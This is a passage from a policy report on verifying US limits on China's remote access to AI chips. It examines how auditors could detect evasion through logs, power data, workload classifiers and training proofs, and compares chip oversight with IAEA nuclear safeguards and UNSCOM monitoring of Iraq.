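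| Allocation logs | Which account had which chips, and when | The provider can edit them |
| Billing records | How many chip-hours each account paid for | Another company may pay |
| Power data | How hard the building's servers were working overall | It does not identify customers |

Avellar and Grunewald warn that ownership checks may miss a well-hidden owner if the screening software's records are incomplete or outdated.

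Under the proposal, providers would report each customer's total computing twice a year, based on allocation logs and billing records. A provider that can't measure utilisation could assume a standard value or estimate it from power consumption.

The November rule limits capacity at any one time rather than total operations, so half-yearly totals can miss violations. A customer that rented 3,000 H200s for three weeks would have nearly four times the permitted capacity but use only 63,000 chip-days. Keeping 757 for six months would stay within the limit but use about 138,000 chip-days, so the second customer would look like the bigger concern in the report. Auditors need logs with dates and times to find each customer's peak capacity.

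Comparing a provider's rental reports with its customers' payments can expose careless lies. Suppose a provider reports renting 700 H200s to a Chinese customer but really rents it 1,400. If the report were true, the customer would pay for about 1.5 million chip-hours over 90 days, so an auditor who finds payments for 3 million will know that something is wrong. The customer could hide the extra usage by paying half the bill through a front company.

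Power data would not help in that case. The extra 700 chips draw about 0.9 megawatts whether a Chinese company or a Malaysian hospital is using them. Meter readings can reveal that a data centre is doing more work than it has declared, but not that the provider has attributed the work to the wrong customer.

### Splitting the work

One provider's count can be accurate and still miss most of the computing power a customer rents. Suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H200s from each of four unconnected cloud providers. Each provider correctly counts about 11.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. But the company is renting 3,000 chips with a total of 47.5 million TPP, almost four times the limit.

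Renting clusters from four competing providers in this way may be legal. The rule adds up capacity within a data centre or across linked ones, and four competitors that share nothing are hard to describe as a unified whole. The customer can still connect the four clusters itself over the internet, without any of the providers knowing about the others.

Long-distance connections are slow, so splitting one training run across providers makes it somewhat less efficient. But engineers have developed methods in which each site trains alone for a while and then exchanges a compressed update with the others. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips from 30 independent providers across three continents. That is small by current standards, and a much larger model would be harder to train this way. Many other jobs need no connection between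 sites. A company could run separate experiments at each provider, or use one cluster for training and the other three to serve its users.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about their customers, much as banks do to detect fraud. Someone could then add up everything that one parent company rents:

total capacity = sum of the capacity rented by all its subsidiaries from all providers

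The total is only a minimum, because any subsidiary or provider missing from the list makes it too low. Providers may also be reluctant to show competitors their customer lists. Reporting only to BIS would reduce that problem, though foreign privacy laws could still restrict what providers report. BIS would also have to extend the limit to unlinked data centres before it could act on the total.

### The recommender exemption

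The exemption for recommender systems depends on what the chips are computing, whereas the provisions discussed so far depend on who the customer is and how much it rents. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the exemption by saying that recommenders "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. This is reasonable as policy, since a system that recommends videos has little obvious use in designing weapons.

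The companies most likely to claim the exemption also develop large language models, including ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, and the online retailer Alibaba. Checking their line of business doesn't help a verifier, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can easily explain a very large order. The check usually helps with other customers, since a retailer with a few thousand customers, for example, has no need for 50,000 chips.

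Diverting a fairly small part of an exempt fleet would be enough for a violation. A company that rents 5,000 H200s for its recommender would reach that point by moving 758 of them, or 15%, to a language model. Running the language model on all 5,000 chips for about three hours and 40 minutes each night would give it the same computing time as running it on 758 chips all day. Demand for recommendations falls when users are asleep, so the company may have idle chips then.

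Traditional recommenders do leave a distinctive trace. They store a list of numbers for every user and item, often in tables far too large for one chip. To make a recommendation, they look up a few of these lists and feed them into a fairly small neural network, so they spend much of their time fetching data and relatively little on arithmetic. Training a language model is mostly arithmetic. Thousands of chips multiply large matrices for weeks, stopping at regular intervals to exchange results. The difference shows up in power draw, memory activity and traffic between chips.

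But recommenders are becoming more like language models. Zhai and colleagues at Meta (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, built a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters that treats a user's past actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. It kept improving as they increased the training computation, up to roughly the scale of GPT-3. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a recommender of this kind that reached 23.7% utilisation in training, which the company considered close to what language-model developers achieve. Power readings may not be enough to distinguish such a system from the models that BIS wants to control.

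### Telling workloads apart

Ansari describes classifiers that distinguished AI training from other kinds of work with 95% accuracy. They don't solve this problem, because training a recommender is also AI training. The verifier needs to distinguish between two neural networks that may have a similar design.

Even a classifier that could make this distinction correctly 95% of the time would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 groups of chips claim the exemption and 20 of them are really training language models. If the classifier is 95% accurate for both violators and honest users, it will flag 19 of the 20 violators and 49 of the 980 honest users. Only 28% of the 68 alarms will be correct. The alarms would help investigators decide where to look, but an alarm alone would not be enough to justify cutting off anyone's chips.

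A dishonest operator would also try to change the result. It could slow the language model down, mix it with genuine recommender work or run useless calculations to disguise the pattern. All of these waste computing power. If a disguise halves the speed of the work, the operator needs twice as many chips, which is much harder for someone with 800 than for someone with 5,000 exempt chips, many of them idle at night. Such disguises would make the classifier miss more of the 20 violators, and it would still flag the 49 honest users.

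To judge a classifier, BIS would need to know how well it works against an expert trying to fool it and how much computing power the disguise wastes.

### Proving what a chip has computed

Instead of guessing from the outside, a verifier could ask the operator to prove what the chips did. Jia and colleagues set out one method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021):

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model and records which data came next.
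2. The verifier chooses some of the intervals between saved copies.
3. The verifier repeats the training for those intervals, starting from the earlier copy.
4. If each result closely matches the next saved copy, the record is probably genuine.

The verifier can repeat a random sample of the job's intervals instead of the whole job. If 5% of the intervals are false and repeating a false interval always exposes it, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the verifier has to allow a small error when comparing results.

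That allowance leaves some room for cheating. Fang and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), showed that a cheat can construct records that pass these checks without doing the training they describe. They doubted that anyone could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

Cryptographic proofs give a much stronger guarantee. The operator produces a short mathematical proof that it carried out each step correctly, and the verifier can check it without seeing the data or the model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes a system that does this. Checking a proof took a fraction of a second, but producing one took about 15 minutes for a single training step on an image model with 10 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, about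 67,000 times as many, and took many thousands of steps to train.

Proofs are more practical for a model that is already in use. In *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025), the operator saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it produces each answer. A verifier with the same model can repeat the calculation and compare fingerprints. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. TOPLOC is designed for language models, but a similar check might show that a declared recommender had produced a given set of recommendations.

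All of these methods verify work that the operator has declared. To enforce the exemption, a verifier also needs to show that the chips did nothing else, which means accounting for all of their time. Suppose that the operator of 5,000 H200s provides valid proofs for work equal to 35% of their peak capacity, while power readings suggest that the true figure is between 35% and 45%. The unexplained work could be as much as 10% of the peak:

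5,000 × 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 1,250 chips running at 40% utilisation

That is well over the 758 needed to exceed the threshold. The operator could be in violation even if every proof is genuine, so the proofs are of little use until the power estimate is much more precise.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines how states could close such gaps with security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think these could eventually work together, but note that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under pressure.

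For now it would be simpler to send an engineer to read the program and examine the model. The engineer would usually recognise a recommender quickly, since it contains data about users and products. BIS could also require exempt work to run on servers with no connection to the company's other clusters, which would leave less to inspect. But recommendation algorithms are valuable trade secrets, and China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports in 2020, so a Chinese company might need Beijing's permission to allow the inspection.

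### Reactions to the rule

The rule's stated purpose is to treat remote access more like physical shipment. According to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and BIS issued it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS, which has a small staff, now has to enforce the rule.

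Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. But he called remote access a "feature" of the previous policy, not a loophole.

Companies reacted before BIS had publicly enforced the rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). NVIDIA reportedly told its partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. The new country-based licences, rather than the limit on remote access, may explain some of this. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and use overseas data centres mainly to run finished models.

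Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' export controls, and that it was consulting the affected companies (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026). BIS will need this kind of help from other governments because the logs and company records are mostly outside the United States. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

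Analysts doubt that the rule will stop China from renting American chips. After it took effect, SemiAnalysis forecast that large Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029 (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). Konstantin Pilz, founder of the research group Center for Technology and Statecraft, expects smuggling networks to respond to the new country-based licences by moving to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

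The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, since nobody exports the chips inside them. Pilz's group estimates that these supply about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. It attributes most of that to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026, with a plausible range of 10,000 to 200,000. Even at the B200's rating, 60,000 chips come to about 180 times the limit that applies abroad. Some of them may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still owns a 19.9% stake, rather than a Chinese AI laboratory.

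Rogelberg also cites the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, which suggests that Chinese companies mostly prefer to rent in third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily in the United States. American officials could demand logs from a data centre in Virginia without asking a foreign government, so the rule doesn't cover the rentals that are easiest to verify.

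## Nuclear safeguards: accounting for declared material

Most states already have to account for their plutonium and uranium, while few cloud providers have ever had to account for everything their chips do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, compares what each state declares about its nuclear material with what its inspectors count, weigh and measure. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards.

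Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. A state's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) normally covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA admits that it cannot give absolute assurance that states aren't diverting material, but it tries to make early detection likely enough to deter them.

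### From a political aim to a sample size

Keeping all peaceful nuclear material out of bombs is a political aim. To plan a visit, an inspector also needs to know how much missing material matters, how soon somebody must notice the loss and how high the detection probability should be.

The amount that matters is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, so they are not the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

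The IAEA sets its "timeliness goals", which are targets for how soon a diversion must be detected, with the material's "conversion time" in mind. This is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
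| The same materials as oxides or other fresh compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state could in theory finish the weapon's parts before inspectors noticed the loss. It would still have to assemble the weapon, and the conversion time does not include that step.

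The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. It then works out how many items to check:

sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, and β is the chance the IAEA will accept of missing the diversion. D is the smallest number of items a thief could empty to collect one significant quantity. This formula is close to the earlier sampling formula, rearranged to give the number of draws.

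Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A thief needs eight cans, so D is 8. For a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can, β is 0.1 and inspectors have to check 251 cans. A 50% chance requires checking 83 cans, and a 20% chance requires 28. The 8 kg figure comes at least approximately from the physics of bombs, but choosing 90% over 50% is a judgement about risk and cost.

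The thief could instead take 80 grams from each of 100 cans. A random sample would then be much more likely to include a can with material missing, but a can that is 92% full is harder to recognise than an empty one. Inspectors therefore divide the sample between methods. They might give most of the sampled cans a quick radiation test, which exposes empties and dummies, and measure a few precisely.

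### Balancing the books

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. The state passes reports of these changes to the IAEA, along with the plant's design and regular lists of what is in stock. From time to time, typically once a year, the operator measures the whole stock and inspectors check the result. The IAEA then calculates:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

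If the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums, the difference between the amount on record and the amount found should be zero. Any other result means that someone made a mistake or something is missing. For powders, liquids and gases, the difference is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and filters.

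A state that wants to hide a diversion can falsify records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant while inspectors visit. Borrowing fails if inspectors arrive at both plants at the same time. The IAEA also inspects fuel factories at random and at short notice. The operator files its data in an electronic "mailbox" as it works, so it cannot adjust its account after learning that an inspector is coming.

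### Instruments, seals and cameras

Inspectors can identify nuclear material by the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off. They also weigh containers and send small samples to laboratories. A dummy fuel assembly might carry the right serial number, like the replica servers in the Super Micro case, but it would not give off the right radiation.

Measuring everything at every visit would take too long, so inspectors put seals on containers they have already checked. The simplest seal is a wire loop with a unique pattern of marks. Others send light through a loop of optical fibre and log each time someone opens the loop. A seal shows whether someone has opened the container, but it doesn't stop them. Inspectors have to examine the container as well as the seal, since a thief might cut through the back and leave the seal untouched. Cameras and radiation detectors cover the time between visits,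 and some send data straight to the IAEA.

A forklift can break a seal by accident, so a broken seal doesn't prove theft. Inspectors measure the contents again to check whether any material is missing. Where remeasuring would be difficult, the IAEA normally relies on two separate safeguards, such as a seal and a camera.

Seals would work well on chips in storage, which don't respond to pings. They would be a nuisance in a working data centre, where staff would have to break a seal whenever they replaced a faulty chip.

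### What inspectors may see

A safeguards agreement gives IAEA inspectors firmer rights than American officials have in China, where the Ministry of Commerce sets the date of each visit. For routine inspections, the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. It may also make some visits without notice.

On a routine visit, inspectors may see only the plant's records and the "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed in advance. To look elsewhere, the IAEA can request a special inspection, but it must consult the state first. The state can also reject individual inspectors. An Additional Protocol, a measure developed in response to the discovery of Iraq's undeclared programme, gives inspectors wider access. According to the IAEA, 144 states had one in force by mid-2025.

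### When the error is bigger than a bomb

Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to extract its plutonium, are the hardest places to keep accounts. The IAEA's standard for these plants is a measurement error of about 1%. Consider a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant:

8,000 × 0.01 = 80 kg

80 ÷ 8 = 10 significant quantities

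The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so the books of an honest plant will quite often be out by that much. If inspectors raised an alarm each time, they would accuse honest operators constantly. The IAEA generally keeps the chance of a false alarm to around 1%, which here means ignoring any shortfall below about 186 kg. With one balance a year and normally distributed errors, the chance of an alarm would be:

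| Plutonium taken in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 1.3% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 9% |
| 186 kg | 23 | 50% |
| 289 kg | 36 | 90% |

Losing enough plutonium for a bomb would barely change the chance of an alarm.

Accounting for the plutonium every month helps detect a sudden theft. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so the measurement error falls to 6.7 kg and the alarm threshold to about 16 kg. These figures ignore the extra difficulty of measuring plutonium inside a running plant. But a state could take 0.7 kg a month and have 8 kg within a year. Averaging over many months also doesn't remove the error of a badly calibrated instrument, because its readings are off in the same direction every time. The IAEA therefore can't rely on accounting alone at such plants. It adds cameras, seals and automatic monitors, and its agreements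 allow practically continuous inspections.

### The same sums for chips

Nobody has to dissolve a chip to find out how much of it there is. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 1,200 and sends away 150:

10,000 + 1,200 − 150 = 11,050

Chips are much easier to safeguard than plutonium in that inspectors can count them exactly. If they count 11,020 genuine chips, exactly 30 are missing. An error of 1%, as in the reprocessing plant, would be about 110 chips, which is too large to detect a loss of 30.

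A state that joins the safeguards system begins by reporting all its nuclear material, and inspectors check that report. AI chips have no central register, so nobody has an equivalent opening count for the world as a whole. An inspector can account for every chip recorded at one building while a second building nearby holds chips that appear in no records.

Chips also have no significant quantity. For illustration, take the 758 H200s that exceed the limit in the November 2026 rule on rented computing. They would fill about 95 eight-chip servers. If a complete list showed a million H200s in 125,000 servers, the IAEA's formula gives:

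125,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/95)) ≈ 3,000 servers

Inspectors would have to test about one server in 42 to have a 90% chance of finding a diversion of that size. The sample would be random, so it could be spread over many buildings.

Chips have something like a conversion time. At the rate worked out earlier, 757 H200s could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's class in about 127 days, so an annual count would be far too late, though a quarterly one might be just in time. Someone who diverted 3,000 chips could finish in about a month, so the timeliness goal would have to get shorter as the possible theft got larger. With plutonium, a larger theft allows more bombs but doesn't necessarily make the first one any sooner.

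### The size of the system

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2023 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 11 days per site, though a plutonium plant gets far more than a hospital with a little uranium. The IAEA has somewhat fewer than 300 inspectors and spends roughly €150 million a year of its regular budget on safeguards.

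Judging by these figures, staffing would probably not be the main obstacle to inspecting chips. At 11 days each, inspecting the 88 large data centres that could hold all the chips approved for China would take just under 1,000 days a year, or about 7% of the time that IAEA inspectors spend in the field. BIS, which had about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024, would struggle to provide that much time, but even a modestly sized international agency could.

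### Losing access in Iran

Inspectors with a legal right to enter still depend on the state to let them in. Israel attacked nuclear facilities in Iran between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2026).

Inspectors have since returned to some undamaged facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let them back into the bombed ones and that Western governments accuse it of "stonewalling". In the latest quarter, inspectors carried out inspections only at the Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

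The IAEA last estimated Iran's most highly enriched uranium (up to 60% uranium-235) at 440.9 kg, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. That estimate dates from the day the attacks began, and EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the IAEA cannot establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that its goal was to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, but the stockpile has now gone unverified for about 18 months.

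Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. A declaration like this has little value until inspectors can check it. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

According to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi calls access "Iran's legal obligation". Iran cites security concerns, and its nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026. Whatever Iran's motives, an accurate list of the material's locations could help attackers as well as inspectors. The owners of large data centres might raise the same objection to a detailed register.

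### What favours the comparison

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under international export guidelines has between 6 and 59. An inspectorate could therefore start its count at a handful of factories and follow each new chip from there, although this would not cover chips already sold.

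Training the most advanced models also takes very large buildings. Belfield projects that a leading training run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Ansari writes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. Both points apply to the largest projects. But a cluster of 758 chips draws about a megawatt and could fit unnoticed inside an ordinary commercial building.

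### What counts against it

Nuclear work leaves traces that inspectors can find even after the equipment has been removed. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory can work out from microscopic particles what enrichment took place there. Border officials can also detect smuggled nuclear material by its radiation. Chips emit nothing distinctive and leave no residue, so an empty warehouse that held 5,000 servers last month looks like any other.

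The most important difference is that finding everything in place tells an inspector much less about how chips are used than about how plutonium is used. Plutonium in a sealed can is not in a bomb, so counting it largely shows what the state is doing with it. But chips run in their declared racks whatever they are used for, so even a perfect count would not verify their end use.

Reactors offer a closer parallel. A state can misuse a declared reactor without removing any declared fuel, by putting extra uranium inside to make plutonium. To catch this at research reactors, the IAEA can measure the temperature and flow of the cooling water and calculate how much power the reactor has produced. Inspectors can likewise use power readings to detect undeclared work at a data centre, but this is harder because a cloud provider may have thousands of customers, while a reactor has only a few declared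 jobs.

Chips also go out of date. The significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades because the physics of bombs doesn't change. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so any significant quantity set for chips would need regular revision, as the supercomputer limits did in the 1990s. Obsolescence also helps inspectors, because chips that went missing ten years ago matter less every year, while plutonium that went missing in 1990 could still go into a weapon.

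Recovering diverted chips may not undo the harm, because copies of a model trained on them may still exist. The largest models take up terabytes, though, and Ansari notes that this may make copying them somewhat easier to detect.

Private ownership seems a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Companies also own many nuclear plants, and the state that signs the safeguards agreement requires them to cooperate. The IAEA can draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive process and measure only the material that enters and leaves. Inspectors could likewise count the chips entering and leaving a data centre, though they would again learn nothing about end use.

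The lack of a treaty is harder to overcome. Iran agreed to inspections, which gives the IAEA a legal basis for demanding them, but China has made no such promise about chips. The NPT also offers little precedent for China and the United States, the two countries that matter most here. Both are among the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, for which the IAEA's conclusions cover only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

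### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Belfield wants an international AI agency to set standards and inspect data centres. Under a companion treaty, only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips. The treaty is meant to persuade states to accept inspectors by offering them access to these chips in return. That incentive looks weaker now that China has held up imports of H200 chips that the United States had already approved.

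Belfield cites several writers who reject the comparison, including Afina and Lewis, Watson, and Drexel and Depp. One objection is that the main powers agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous when the IAEA began in 1957, but don't agree about advanced AI. Belfield sees more agreement than the critics do and expects tests of new models to provide further evidence. That may help, but governments that agree a technology is dangerous can still refuse to let foreigners inspect it.

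Critics also say that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of training, which requires expensive equipment and a lot of energy. This answers the objection well for chips but poorly for models that somebody has already trained and copied.

Watson argues that the IAEA model has "already failed", whereas Belfield says that by most assessments it has been remarkably successful. Iran provides evidence for both sides. Inspectors can't get in, but they know to within a fraction of a kilogram how much nuclear material they have lost track of. Nobody can estimate the number of chips smuggled to China with comparable precision.

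Ansari considers Mueller's objection the strongest sceptical position. Mueller calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control of the world's computer networks, which is unrealistic at best. The strength of this objection depends on whether developers can train the best models across many scattered sites. Belfield concedes that the case for an agency would be much weaker if they could. Ansari thinks that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

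On the other side, Ansari quotes Baker's view that, with some preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already overcome. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the nuclear regime as one model for a system that could halt dangerous training runs through chip registers, production quotas and audits. The paper explicitly does not assume that governments have the will to build such a system, so it leaves the hardest problem, political will, unsolved.

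Time is another difficulty. Belfield accepts that building these institutions may take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Ansari estimates that the chip features most useful to a treaty, such as built-in meters that count operations, would take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few allied countries.

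Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe what inspectors might do at the factories. They propose fitting each AI chip with a small security processor that could prove how its owner had used it. Inspectors from rival blocs would watch production together, tamper-evident packaging would protect shipments, and a laboratory would test about one finished device in 1,000. If somebody had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one would be:

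1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Rival states could also each supply their own security processor for the same chip, so that neither had to trust the other's. The plan still depends on finding chips outside the system. Aarne and Petrie want a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, and expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations, as they do with nuclear weapons technology. Aarne and Petrie accept that small numbers of unregistered chips would probably escape detection.

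## Iraq after 1991: undeclared sites and tagged dual-use machines

For years before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq secretly built a weapons programme that ran "from mine to weapon", as a veteran of the later inspections says in *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, an interview published by PNNL, a US government laboratory.

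After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made Iraq accept much wider inspections. UN teams tagged and filmed ordinary factory machines to check that nobody was using them to make weapons. This monitoring is the closest precedent for verifying the end use of AI chips.

### What the inspectors missed

PNNL's *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK* explains that every part of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme began at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre south of Baghdad that the IAEA already inspected. Tuwaitha had hundreds of buildings, but inspectors could enter only four locations: two small reactors, a fuel store and a fuel workshop. They visited twice a year, in April and November, so Iraq could use even those buildings for other work between inspections.

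Iraq's main method of enriching uranium used large magnets to separate the lighter uranium-235 atoms from the rest. In 1987 it hired a Yugoslav firm to build a plant at Tarmiya that could produce 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to NTI, and decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat. It declared neither plant to the IAEA.

The war came before either plant had produced much. According to Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq told inspectors that it had made 640 grams of uranium at Tuwaitha with an average enrichment of 7.2%, and 685 grams at Tarmiya with an average of 3%:

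640 × 0.072 + 685 × 0.03 ≈ 67 grams of uranium-235

That is less than 0.3% of the 25 kg in a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

Iraq's accounts of its declared material were largely accurate. After the war, inspectors found that the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors was still there. Safeguards specialists distinguish between the correctness of a declaration (whether what it lists is accurate) and its completeness (whether it leaves anything out). Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked correctness, because it assumed that a country that had signed the NPT would comply with it.

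The IAEA might have found part of the programme without any new powers. Iraq was trying to buy centrifuges, another enrichment technology, from abroad, and by the late 1980s this had left traces in public sources and some countries' intelligence files. But it built the magnet-based equipment almost entirely at home, and hardly anyone outside Iraq noticed. Export records would similarly miss AI chips that China makes itself.

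### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for the Additional Protocol, which a state can sign on top of its existing safeguards agreement. A state that signs has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces to test for traces of enrichment. Under these rules, an inspector at Tuwaitha could have asked to see any other building there the same day.

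The IAEA also began to assess each state as a whole. Its analysts compare a state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, scientific papers and equipment purchases to find inconsistencies. For example, if a country with no declared enrichment plant buys centrifuge parts, they can ask why. Similarly, analysts could compare a company's declared chips with its electricity contracts and the models it publishes.

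Inspectors still find it hard to establish that a state's declarations are complete. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material.

### An inventory of machines

The cease-fire terms of April 1991 banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Both had to destroy what remained of the old programmes and then make sure Iraq did not restart them.

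The second task involved equipment that Iraq was allowed to keep. A pesticide plant can make ingredients for nerve gas, and a brewery's fermenters can grow anthrax. Iraq could also keep making short-range missiles, using many of the machines it would need to make banned ones.

UNSCOM described its monitoring in a January 1999 report forwarded to the Security Council (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). Iraq refused for two years to accept UNSCOM's monitoring plan, then accepted it in November 1993. It had already sent some information about its dual-use equipment, but UNSCOM immediately rejected this as inadequate (UNSCOM, 1994). During 1994, teams of experts visited the sites, recorded what each one could make, and decided how often inspectors should return and whether cameras would help.

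The list eventually included more than 300 sites, some of which came under more than one type of monitoring:

| | Missile | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | About 80 | 166 | Over 250 |
| Tagged dual-use machines | 38 | 833 | 1,334 |
| Cameras | 74 at 15 sites | 30 at 7 sites | At some sites |
| Resident team | 5–7 people | 12–14 people | 8–10 people |

UN inspectors tagged about 2,200 dual-use machines with tamper-evident labels. Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before moving a tagged piece of chemical equipment, and UNSCOM could refuse. It refused several times because the move would have created a plant that could make weapons without modification. Iraq complained in its own account, *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, that late replies had cost it money. A cloud provider would find such a rule much harder to work under, since it may assign the same chip to several customers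 in a day.

UNSCOM also tagged several thousand of the army's permitted missiles, to make sure that nobody extended their range. Up to three times a year it chose as many as 10% of them to check. Because the army was worried about security, Iraq got the list ten days in advance and chose where to present the missiles. With three full rounds a year, the chance of checking one particular missile within three years was:

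1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 61%

If Iraq had modified 20 missiles, a single round would have had an 88% chance of including at least one.

Ten days' notice would ruin most inspections, but it did less harm here because a broken tag could not be repaired before the inspectors arrived. Stickers like those in the Super Micro case, which allegedly came off with a hair dryer, would not have been good enough. UNSCOM's checks found no forbidden modifications, but they covered only the missiles that Iraq had declared.

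### Watching the machines work

UNSCOM could not watch every step of missile production, so it chose about 50 "check points", stages that critical parts had to pass through. One was flow forming, in which a machine shapes spinning metal into a section of a rocket's combustion chamber. Cameras filmed most of these points continuously. By counting the sections, inspectors could estimate how many missiles Iraq could build and notice if any parts went missing. Cameras at the engine test stands recorded declared tests and would also have recorded undeclared ones.

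Resident inspectors also made about 350 visits a year to missile sites, mostly without notice. At chemical sites, 23 air samplers collected evidence of what the plants were making, and inspectors replaced the samplers' magazines every four weeks. Other sensors logged electricity use.

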